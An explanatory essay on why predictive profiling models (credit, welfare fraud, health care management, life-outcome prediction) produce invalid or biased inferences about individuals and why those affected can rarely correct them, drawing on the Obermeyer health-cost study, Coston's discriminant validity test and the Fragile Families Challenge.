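# Invalid and biased predictions about people, and why those affected can rarely correct them

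## Background: how a model infers something about a person

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about an individual. Banks use it to estimate who will default on a loan, insurers to estimate who will have an accident, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and employers to sort applicants. The result is usually a number or a category, and the institution treats the person accordingly. This result is called a predictive inference, which is a statement about a person that a model derives from data, rather than one the person gave or someone observed.

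Researchers in computer science, law and the social sciences have argued that many of these inferences are invalid or biased, and that the people they concern can rarely do much about them. They describe several different faults, and fixing one often leaves the others in place. Telling these faults apart requires some idea of how a model produces a score.

### Provided, observed and inferred data

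The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), issued by the European Union's data protection authorities as the Article 29 Working Party, distinguish data that people provide (answers to a questionnaire), data observed about them (the location an app collects) and data derived or inferred about them (a credit score). A car insurer may hold all three kinds on one customer: the address she typed into a form, a sensor's record of sudden braking in her car, and a bad-driver rating that a model inferred from the braking.

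She knows her address and could at least compare the braking record with her memory of the trip, but the rating is new information, and she may not know it exists. An inference can also reveal something a person chose not to disclose. For example, records of someone's food purchases, combined with nutritional data, may indicate their health. A stored inference can also become an input to another model, as when a lender's model uses a credit score that another company's model produced.

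### From a construct to a treatment

Profiling often means inferring something about an individual from the qualities of people who look statistically similar. It starts with a construct, the quality or outcome that an institution cares about. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this term from the quantitative social sciences into the study of algorithms. Their examples include teacher effectiveness, socioeconomic status and the risk that a defendant will reoffend. These are abstractions that nobody can observe directly.

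A model can learn only from recorded data, so the institution picks a target, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. Many American school districts wanted to know how effective their teachers were and used changes in pupils' test scores as the target. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department's target was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy (Coston, 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*). That target does not distinguish claimants who misread a form from those who lied.

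Developers then fit a model to past records. Each record holds a set of features x (age, income, length of claim) and a known value of the target Y, which is 1 or 0. An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the known values as closely as possible. For a new person, whose Y is not yet known, the fitted model turns the features into a score f(x). This score estimates P(Y = 1 | x), which is roughly the share of people with similar records who had the recorded outcome. The institution wants to know P(Y* = 1 | x), where Y* is the construct. The two probabilities agree only to the extent that the target tracks the construct.

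The last step is to set a threshold, the score above which the institution treats a person differently, for example by having an investigator open the file or by sending a refusal. Where the threshold should lie depends on how many cases the staff can handle and on how the institution weighs a missed case against a wrong accusation, so the data alone can't settle it.

Before using a model, developers usually set aside some of the past records and check how well the model predicts them. This check uses the same target as the training, so it cannot show whether the target was badly chosen. One of Coston's examples is an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School. Its developers trained it on earlier admissions decisions, and it learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Anyone who tested it against those decisions would have counted this as success.

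### Four places where a fault can lie

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of an employer that automatically rejects applicants when a model predicts they will leave within a year, and whose managers describe low scorers as lacking diligence. An applicant with a low score could object on quite different grounds.

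The applicant's record may be wrong, for example because a job is missing from her employment history. Even if the record is right, the model may be wrong, because its developers had outcomes only for people the firm hired in the past, and the pattern among them may not hold for the kinds of applicants it used to turn away. Managers may also misread a sound model's forecast of departure as a measure of diligence, although how long people stay depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are available. Finally, even if she probably would leave within a year, the employer still has to show that refusing such people leaves it with a better workforce.

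Rectification is the legal right to make an institution correct inaccurate personal data, and it normally covers only the recorded data. A case from the British benefits system shows what this leaves out. Human Rights Watch, whose findings Jacobs and Wallach summarise, reported that Universal Credit measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Both payments were real, so the claimant had no false entry to correct.

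The Article 29 Working Party said that rectification covers the score as well as the data behind it, but its example suggests that this may help people little. In the example, a local surgery's computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease, and the patient never gets it. The Working Party reasoned that the profile is not necessarily inaccurate, because it is only a claim that the patient is more likely to get the disease, which may be statistically correct. The patient can add a supplementary statement, based for instance on a more detailed examination elsewhere.

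Lawyers disagree about how much further the right goes. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, read the EU's Court of Justice as confining data protection law to the inputs. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, argue that the legal duty of accuracy also covers opinions and inferences, though they say the purpose of the processing determines how accurate the data must be. American credit-reporting law gives consumers a right to correct misinformation in their reports, but no matching right to challenge conclusions drawn from correct facts. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) calls this gap the "accuracy trap".

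### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is how well a score measures the construct it is said to measure. Internal validity is whether the evidence and the study design support the relationship the institution asserts, within the setting studied. External validity is how far that support carries over to the people, places and times for which the institution will use the score. These definitions come from Mukundan and colleagues, who use "internal validity" more broadly than is usual. Elsewhere the term mostly concerns claims about cause and effect.

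Their treatment of test scores gives an idea of how internal validity fails. A university predicts students' performance Y from a standardised test score X₁ and reads the result as a measure of academic potential. Performance also depends on the quality of earlier schooling, X₂, so that Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε. If the university leaves schooling out, the slope b₁ that it estimates for the test score differs from the true coefficient:

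b₁ − β₁ = β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Better schools raise both test scores and later performance, so the right-hand side is positive, and part of the effect of schooling appears in the slope as an effect of the test score. The forecast may still be accurate, but when a student from a worse school is told that she has limited potential, that judgment partly reflects the quality of her school.

External validity can fail without any change to the model. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays performed unevenly across hospitals, with evidence that such models could exploit hospital-specific information.

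Some inferences from data can be valid. The same paper gives the example of detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, where construct validity is achievable. Doctors define the condition clinically, it leaves visible marks on the retina, and the software agrees closely with ophthalmologists. Whether a clinic should base referrals on the software requires separate evidence. Integrity, dangerousness and potential have no comparable link to what the files contain, and much of the criticism of profiling concerns constructs like these.

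Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same person agree. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of unreliable scores from the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City middle-school teacher with over 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so at least one of the scores did not measure it. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity, but it is not sufficient. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but gives the wrong weight.

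Errors can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research showing that both men and women exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging many such reports does not cancel the error, and anyone who treats it as random noise will misjudge the difference between men and women. Similar errors in arrest records or medical bills would misrepresent whole groups of people.

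For construct validity, Jacobs and Wallach propose seven checks:

- Do the scores look plausible (face validity)?
- Does the target capture the whole of the construct (content validity)?
- Do the scores agree with established measures of the same thing (convergent validity)?
- Do they avoid picking up something else (discriminant validity)?
- Do they predict related facts that the model did not use (predictive validity)?
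- Do they bear out substantive hypotheses about the construct (hypothesis validity)?
- What happens when institutions act on them (consequential validity)?

Validity is a matter of degree. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score from a model of this type despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. This mismatch counts against the model's convergent validity, which is its agreement with other measures of the same thing.

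Coston developed a statistical test of discriminant validity. The analyst names an outcome that the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race, and compares the algorithm's average error in predicting it with its average error on each acceptable target. The algorithm passes only if the evidence shows that it predicts every acceptable target better than the named outcome. In an example using admissions data, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not race. An algorithm that fails may still have discriminant validity, because the test can miss it, and passing does not establish other aspects of validity.

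### How often the flag is wrong

A model can be valid enough to be useful and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, a model might screen 10,000 benefit claimants, 5% of whom have made an inaccurate claim (this share is called the base rate). If it catches 80% of the inaccurate claims and wrongly flags 10% of the accurate ones, it flags 400 inaccurate claims and 950 accurate ones, so about 70% of its flags are wrong.

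| | Inaccurate claim | Accurate claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the model flags, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom it misses, here 100 of 500, or 20%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who lack the property, here 950 of 1,350, or about 70%. People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, which has the same numerator. An agency can truthfully announce that its model wrongly flags only one in ten honest claimants, even though about seven in ten of the people its investigators visit have done nothing wrong.

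The cause is the low base rate. Writing p for the base rate, TPR for the share of cases caught and FPR for the false positive rate,

false discovery rate = (1 − p) · FPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR]

If the base rate were 50%, the same model's false discovery rate would be about 11%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide at a base rate of 5%, because a rule that flagged nobody would classify 95% of claimants correctly, while the model classifies 89.5% correctly.

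A flagged claimant has about a 30% chance of having made an inaccurate claim, against 5% for claimants in general. That may well justify a look at the file, but it would be a bad reason to stop someone's payments. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong flags but misses more inaccurate claims. If the model then caught half the inaccurate claims and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would flag 250 people correctly, still flag 190 wrongly, and miss 250. When two groups have different base rates, equal false positive and false negative rates produce unequal false discovery rates, meaning that the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged differs between the groups. This conflict is behind the dispute over COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending.

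All these rates assume that the target records actual fraud. If some of the 400 people counted as correct flags made honest mistakes, then more than 70% of the people the model flags did not commit fraud, and the table would not show this.

### The research community and its complaints

Much of this criticism has come out of ACM FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The conference grew out of a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning and first met, as FAT*, at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers. It joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. The ninth conference, in Montréal in June 2026, received a record 985 submissions and accepted 325, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the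 FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026).

Much of the early research compared error rates between groups, and one of the two best-paper awards in 2018 went to a study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Jacobs and Wallach's 2021 conference paper moved attention to an earlier point in the process. They argued that many of the harms in the literature come from a mismatch between the construct and the target, which developers cannot see if they treat the two as the same thing. Their argument also applies to fairness, a construct with several conflicting meanings, so a dispute over which error rate to equalise is a dispute about values, even though it is expressed in mathematics.

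The change matters in practice because, as Coston points out, developers commonly respond to unequal error rates by adjusting the model, whereas a failure of validity leads them to ask whether they should be making the prediction at all. By 2026 "evaluations and evaluation practices" was the largest of the conference's six subject areas, with 115 accepted papers, though it covers much besides validity.

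Critics question whether inferences are valid, and they also worry about the people being judged. Wachter and Mittelstadt describe inferences that people cannot predict, understand or refute, and argue that individuals have little control over how others evaluate them.

The affected person may not know that the inference exists, or she may know her score but not what it is based on or what it is supposed to mean.

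Contesting a decision means showing that it was wrong when it was made, so that the institution reverses it. This differs from recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time. Many school districts used test-based scores in deciding whether teachers kept their jobs, often without giving them any way to challenge the result.

The right to rectification may let a person correct their record but leave the score, or the institution's interpretation of it, unchanged.

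A person has little influence over whether anyone draws an inference about her, who receives it, or what they use it for. European law gives her a right to object to some profiling, but an institution can override the objection if it demonstrates compelling grounds, unless the profiling is for direct marketing.

These complaints can hold separately. An agency could fully and clearly explain the model to each of the 950 wrongly flagged claimants, and they would understand the inference but be no better able to refute it. The statement about each of them, that people with similar records often turn out to have made inaccurate claims, is true. Evidence about the individual, such as payslips, can settle whether her claim was accurate, because that can be checked. She has no equivalent evidence when the inference concerns her integrity or something she has not yet done. Mukundan and colleagues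 therefore conclude that the burden of proof should lie with the institution, which would have to support its reading of the score before acting on it.

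## A health score that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated health problems. Patients in them get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointment slots and help coordinating their treatment. Because places are expensive, health systems buy software that scores patients to identify those likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such scores cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used.

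Outside researchers usually have to guess how a commercial model works. This team had the model's inputs, its scores, the outcome its maker had chosen to predict, and medical records showing how the patients fared afterwards, so they could compare health need, which the score was meant to measure, with health spending, which it was trained to predict.

### Patients with the same score

The data covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. Each year the model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

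The researchers counted a score as unbiased if Black and white patients with the same score turned out equally ill on average. With R for the score and H for the patient's health in the year the score covers, the condition is

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Because a count of conditions depends partly on which illnesses doctors diagnose, the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Based on estimates from earlier studies, the diabetes gap alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

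The team ran a simulation to see how this affected places in the programme. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance, so the result is a measure of the gap rather than a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

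Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those put forward, so a simple comparison of these shares would have missed the bias and suggested that they were over-represented. But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients.

### Why spending understated need

The score predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scorers. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Because the score reflected expected cost, Black patients were usually sicker than white patients with the same score, so it was a biased predictor of illness.

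Since everyone in the study had insurance, lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that affect poorer patients more, such as poor transport and the demands of jobs or child care. They also cite evidence that race matters directly. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Less was spent on specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues do not say how much each cause contributes.

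The maker's choice to predict cost was ordinary. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading models by how accurately they predicted cost. The problem also extends beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same bias in models trained on spending in a nationally representative survey.

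### What a patient could have corrected

When the model scored a Black patient too low for how sick she was, her diagnoses, prescriptions and bills could all be accurate, leaving her nothing to correct. The prediction could be accurate too. The model predicted that her care would cost little, and if she still had trouble getting treatment, her bills the next year would have been low.

An explanation of the model would not have helped her much. It would probably have shown that past costs weighed heavily, as *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) points out, but not the unequal access to care that makes those costs misleading. Someone can see the error only by comparing the health of thousands of patients with similar scores by race, which requires the hospital's records.

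The patient's medical chart was evidence of how ill she was. To use it, she would have had to know that the score existed, that the programme was supposed to select patients by how ill they were, and how ill the admitted patients were. A score below the 55th percentile did not prompt her doctor to consider her for the programme.

The doctors also corrected little of the bias when the hospital consulted them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. If the hospital had taken the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

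Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding more information about each patient can make a health score worse. They trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic copy of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released because privacy rules kept the real records closed. One model used 128 measures of current health, and the other added past spending and demographic details, for 150 inputs in all. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme, and it also selected more Black patients.

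The paper gives a condition under which this happens. Write Y for the target, Y* for the construct, Z for the extra input and X for all the others. If the model is linear in Z, then leaving Z out improves (or at least does not worsen) the prediction of Y* whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Adding accurate data on past spending may make estimates of a person's health worse. Among patients who are equally ill today, those with larger bills last year will probably have larger bills next year, but they may be no sicker, and some will be healthier because they have had more care. Extra data would help if spending differed from need only by random noise, but here the difference is systematic.

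### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data, with the same inputs and methods but different targets. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, using records held back from training. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays, which care management is meant to prevent.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
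|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of these targets was defensible, yet the choice between them nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The group selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which matters to a purchaser whose main aim is to save money.

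The team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The team and the manufacturer then changed the model's target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

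This is good evidence that such scores can be repaired. The researchers concluded that "label biases are fixable", "label" being the usual machine-learning term for the target a model is trained to predict. The fix required no new statistical technique, but someone had to notice that the model was predicting cost instead of illness.

### Testing for the wrong target

Coston's test of discriminant validity, published in January 2026, is meant to detect such problems before an institution starts using a model, without a direct measure of the construct. It checks whether the model predicts acceptable targets, which Coston calls permissible outcomes, better than an impermissible one such as race.

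The analyst first converts a model's raw score f(x) into a separate probability for each of these outcomes, because the score itself does not forecast all of them. This step, called Platt scaling, uses data set aside for the purpose to fit the curve p = 1/(1 + exp(A·f(x) + B)), with a separate A and B for each outcome. The analyst then computes the loss, a measure of error, for each person and outcome. Coston mainly uses log loss, which is −ln(p) if the outcome occurred and −ln(1 − p) if it did not, so a confident wrong forecast has a large loss.

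With several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks all the outcomes for each person from best predicted to worst, averages the impermissible outcome's rank across people, and compares that average with what random shuffling would produce. If the impermissible outcome ranks significantly worse than chance, the result is "discriminant"; otherwise it is "indiscriminant". The test limits the risk of wrongly clearing a model to 5% but does not limit the risk of failing to clear a good one, so an "indiscriminant" result is inconclusive.

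Her admissions example used records of American law students. A simple model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for only 2.4%, so the model passed the test for gender. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, which she trained to hide race, did not pass for race either, although a simple comparison of correlations suggested that it would.

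The result for race needs some care because 93% of the students in the data are white. Someone who knew only that figure could predict a student's race with a log loss of about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that splits the class in half, such as above-median grades. Coston presents the rescaling as a guard against differences in base rate, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

One of her additional checks suggests that the effect is real. The score barely distinguished students in the highest family income group, about 8% of the total, from the rest. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, yet the test still returned "indiscriminant" for family income. For race, the AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.63 for the grades the model was trained to predict, so the concern about race does not rest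 on the base rate alone.

When a model fails the test, Coston recommends gathering more data before reconsidering the target, and she warns against adjusting the model until it passes. A pass shows only that the model predicts the permissible outcomes better than the one impermissible outcome the analyst named. For the health score, an analyst could easily have named race, which the score hardly predicted, since the average white patient stood at the 50th percentile and the average Black patient at the 52nd. To catch the fault, the analyst would have had to name spending as impermissible and supply a measure of health to compare it with, and anyone who did that would already have suspected the fault.

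In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such models, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) similarly write that, in their experience, no automated check will reveal that a model has the wrong target. Somebody has to state what the model ought to predict and then measure it.

### How far the repair carries

The hospital could repair its score because it already held diagnoses and blood tests, but these are also imperfect. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) notes that a diagnosis of diabetes depends on how often a person sees a doctor, so a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate the risk of people who rarely go. The *Playbook* acknowledges the same problem with chronic conditions and blood pressure, which can be recorded only when a patient turns up. The true gap in the 2019 study may therefore be larger than the one the researchers measured. Predicting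 illness also doesn't show whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, as health systems assume.

Sometimes an institution can collect the missing measurement. One organisation in the *Playbook* wanted to find people with poorly controlled blood sugar, but many of its patients had never had the test. It trained a model only on patients who had been tested, used it to score the rest, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. In early results, the model disproportionately flagged patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

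The paper suggests that similar solutions apply in finance and criminal justice, but acknowledges that no dataset contains a variable called "creditworthiness" or "criminality". The second point seems to me more important for profiling in general.

The repair worked because someone could check spending against illness. Nobody can check arrests against actual offending in the same way, so when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned from health to crime, they had to simulate the true outcome. Whether a model did better without neighbourhood information depended on what they assumed about neighbourhoods and crime. A better target is available only where someone can independently measure what the model is meant to predict, at least for a sample of people. An institution that wanted to predict a welfare claimant's honesty or a job applicant's diligence would first have to show that it has such a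 measure. If no suitable target exists, the *Playbook* advises organisations to suspend the model or stop using it.

### Since 2019

The product was Impact Pro, sold to hospitals by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study had also found that the model predicted cost well, but criticized using those predictions to choose patients by need.

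Obermeyer and colleagues described releasing an improved score only as a goal for a future version. The 84% reduction comes from the manufacturer's data and does not show that any patient's enrolment changed.

The study prompted other organisations to examine their models. A centre founded at the University of Chicago's business school in November 2019 has helped health systems list their algorithms and check them for bias. Its director told UChicago News that it hardly had to advertise (*New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*). The *Playbook* came out of this work and reports the same kind of fault in other tools. For instance, clinics want to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but their records of missed appointments also include people who could not get there. Emergency departments commonly rank patients partly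 by the resources they are likely to use, and at one large academic medical centre this method caught critical conditions more often in white patients than in Black patients.

*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. That description fits formulas that take race as an input, such as a kidney-function estimate whose adjustment implied that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. The care-management score did not take race as an input, so a review limited to such formulas would miss it.

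New York's financial regulator returned to the subject in July 2024 with a memo requiring insurers to test their use of AI and outside consumer data for unfair discrimination. Insurers that find a disproportionate effect on a demographic group must look for a less biased alternative, and they are responsible for tools they buy from others. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes the memo as covering underwriting and pricing, which are different decisions from choosing patients for extra care.

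## How well children's futures can be predicted

The health score predicted its target accurately, but it was the wrong target. Records of school grades or evictions are much closer to what an institution cares about. The question is whether anyone can predict these outcomes for a particular child, even with very good data.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran a public test of how well children's futures can be predicted. They used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to parents, teachers and eventually the children, at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also visited homes and gave the children vocabulary and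 reading tests.

In 2017 the team had the answers from age 15 but had not yet released them to outside researchers, so it could hold a contest. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half of the families they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's grade point average and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training. They had to predict the same six outcomes for the other half.

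A flexible model can match the records it learned from by memorising their accidents, so a good fit to those records is weak evidence about anyone else. The organisers therefore scored the final entries on a "holdout" set of families whose outcomes no entrant had seen. The measure was R²:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from guessing the average for everyone)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average for the training families, and a negative score means it did worse.

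The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best R² scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is calculated from squared errors, these scores make the models look more accurate than they are. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be if the model predicted the average for every child, and an R² of 0.05 means that it is 2.5% smaller.

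The organisers also built a benchmark, a simple regression with only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. It was only slightly less accurate than the best entry and beat many of the others.

The entries' predictions were also closer to each other than to the true outcomes, and the errors depended much more on the family than on the method. For evictions, layoffs and job training, the large errors were for the families that experienced the event. Only 6% of the training families had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, so a model can give everyone a low probability and rarely be far wrong. Such a model would not help an agency find the families about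 to lose their homes. The same paper points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes with different base rates, so the gap between 0.2 and 0.05 is only a rough comparison.

The poor predictions were not limited to those six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes, the selected model was no better than guessing the average.

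Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes about a parent and 0.02 for outcomes about the young person alone. For each outcome the team also fitted a model with a single variable, and the median gain in R² from using the more complex model was 0.01.

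These results come from half of the sample, because the team is keeping the other half for a final check. A researcher working on one outcome might do better than the automatic procedure, although the procedure roughly matched the Challenge's winners on the outcomes both studies covered.

### Why the predictions missed

In a follow-up to the Challenge, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, examined the prediction of grades, where the best model had an R² of 0.19. They split its expected error into two parts. With Y for the child's grade average, X for everything on record and f(X) for the prediction,

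E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term, irreducible error, is how much grades vary among children whose records are identical. It is called irreducible because no method can remove it while the records stay the same. The second term, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average grade for children with the same record.

Suppose that children with a certain record have an average GPA of 3.0, and one of them gets 2.0. A model that predicts 2.8 has a learning error of 0.2, but a model with no learning error would predict 3.0 and miss this child's GPA by a whole point.

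Whether more data would help depends on the kind of data. Adding more families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding more questions about each family can reduce irreducible error, but it also makes the average outcome for each set of answers harder to learn, because fewer families share the same answers. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and let only pairs of them interact, the model would have to estimate 500,500 coefficients from the Challenge's 2,121 training families.

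To find out what made up the irreducible part, the team interviewed 73 people in 40 families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction. Bella had a settled early childhood, but after the age-9 survey her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He went to school online, and in the term the survey happened to cover, he was working unsupervised in the basement and often playing video games. After his mother moved him back upstairs, his grades recovered.

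Other prediction errors came from things that a survey at age 9 could have recorded. Lola, who did better than predicted, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her predicted grade average was 2.71 and her actual one was 1.25.

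Forty stories told after the event can't show how much of the error each cause explains, and it is easy to find a reason for a bad grade after learning of it. The researchers say only that such events may have caused the errors. They looked for a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions but did not find one. Even if everything in Bella's file at age 9 was accurate, leaving her nothing to correct, the forecast would still have been wrong about her.

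### Larger registers and language models

A survey of a few thousand families may be too small for accurate predictions. Governments in northern Europe hold records on whole populations, and *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) presented life2vec, the best-known attempt to use them. Life2vec is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on Danish health and employment records. It treats each person's life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. These sequences contain information about who will die early and about other outcomes.

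Two features of the work limit what it implies for institutions. The team divided people between training and testing at random, so the model was tested on people who had lived through the same years as those it was trained on. But an agency has to predict outcomes in a later period, when the old patterns may have changed. Danish rules also restrict the data to scientific use.

Several later studies use existing language models. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapts one with 24 billion parameters to survey data on about 65,000 people, and it outperforms traditional models across 18 tasks. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turns Swedish records into text to predict who will move house. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) uses essays that British children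 born in 1958 wrote at school. Predictions from the essays compared well with those from genetic data and expert judgment. The researchers caution that that generation's school careers may differ from those of today's pupils.

These are gains over other methods, and a model can improve on them while still being wrong about many individuals. A Dutch contest gives a better idea of absolute accuracy. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147 researchers who were asked to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams worked with a survey of 1,382 people, and a smaller group also had registers covering about 6 million.

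The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the share of actual parents whom the model identified with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. F1 is 1 when both shares are 100%.

| Best model | Actual parents identified | Predicted parents who had a child | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register data | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Survey data | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |

Ensembles of decision trees, a long-established method, won both parts. A version of life2vec and a language model, each adapted to the Dutch registers, scored 0.57. Adding register data brought only marginal gains beyond about 100,000 training records. Births were more common in the survey sample (22% against 15%), which explains part of the difference between the two rows. But when the organisers ran both winning models on the same people, the register model still had the larger error.

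The survey's advantage came largely from a question about whether and when people intended to have a child. A model using only the answer to that question scored 0.64. Asking people about their plans worked better than using decades of official records about them, at least for an outcome they partly choose.

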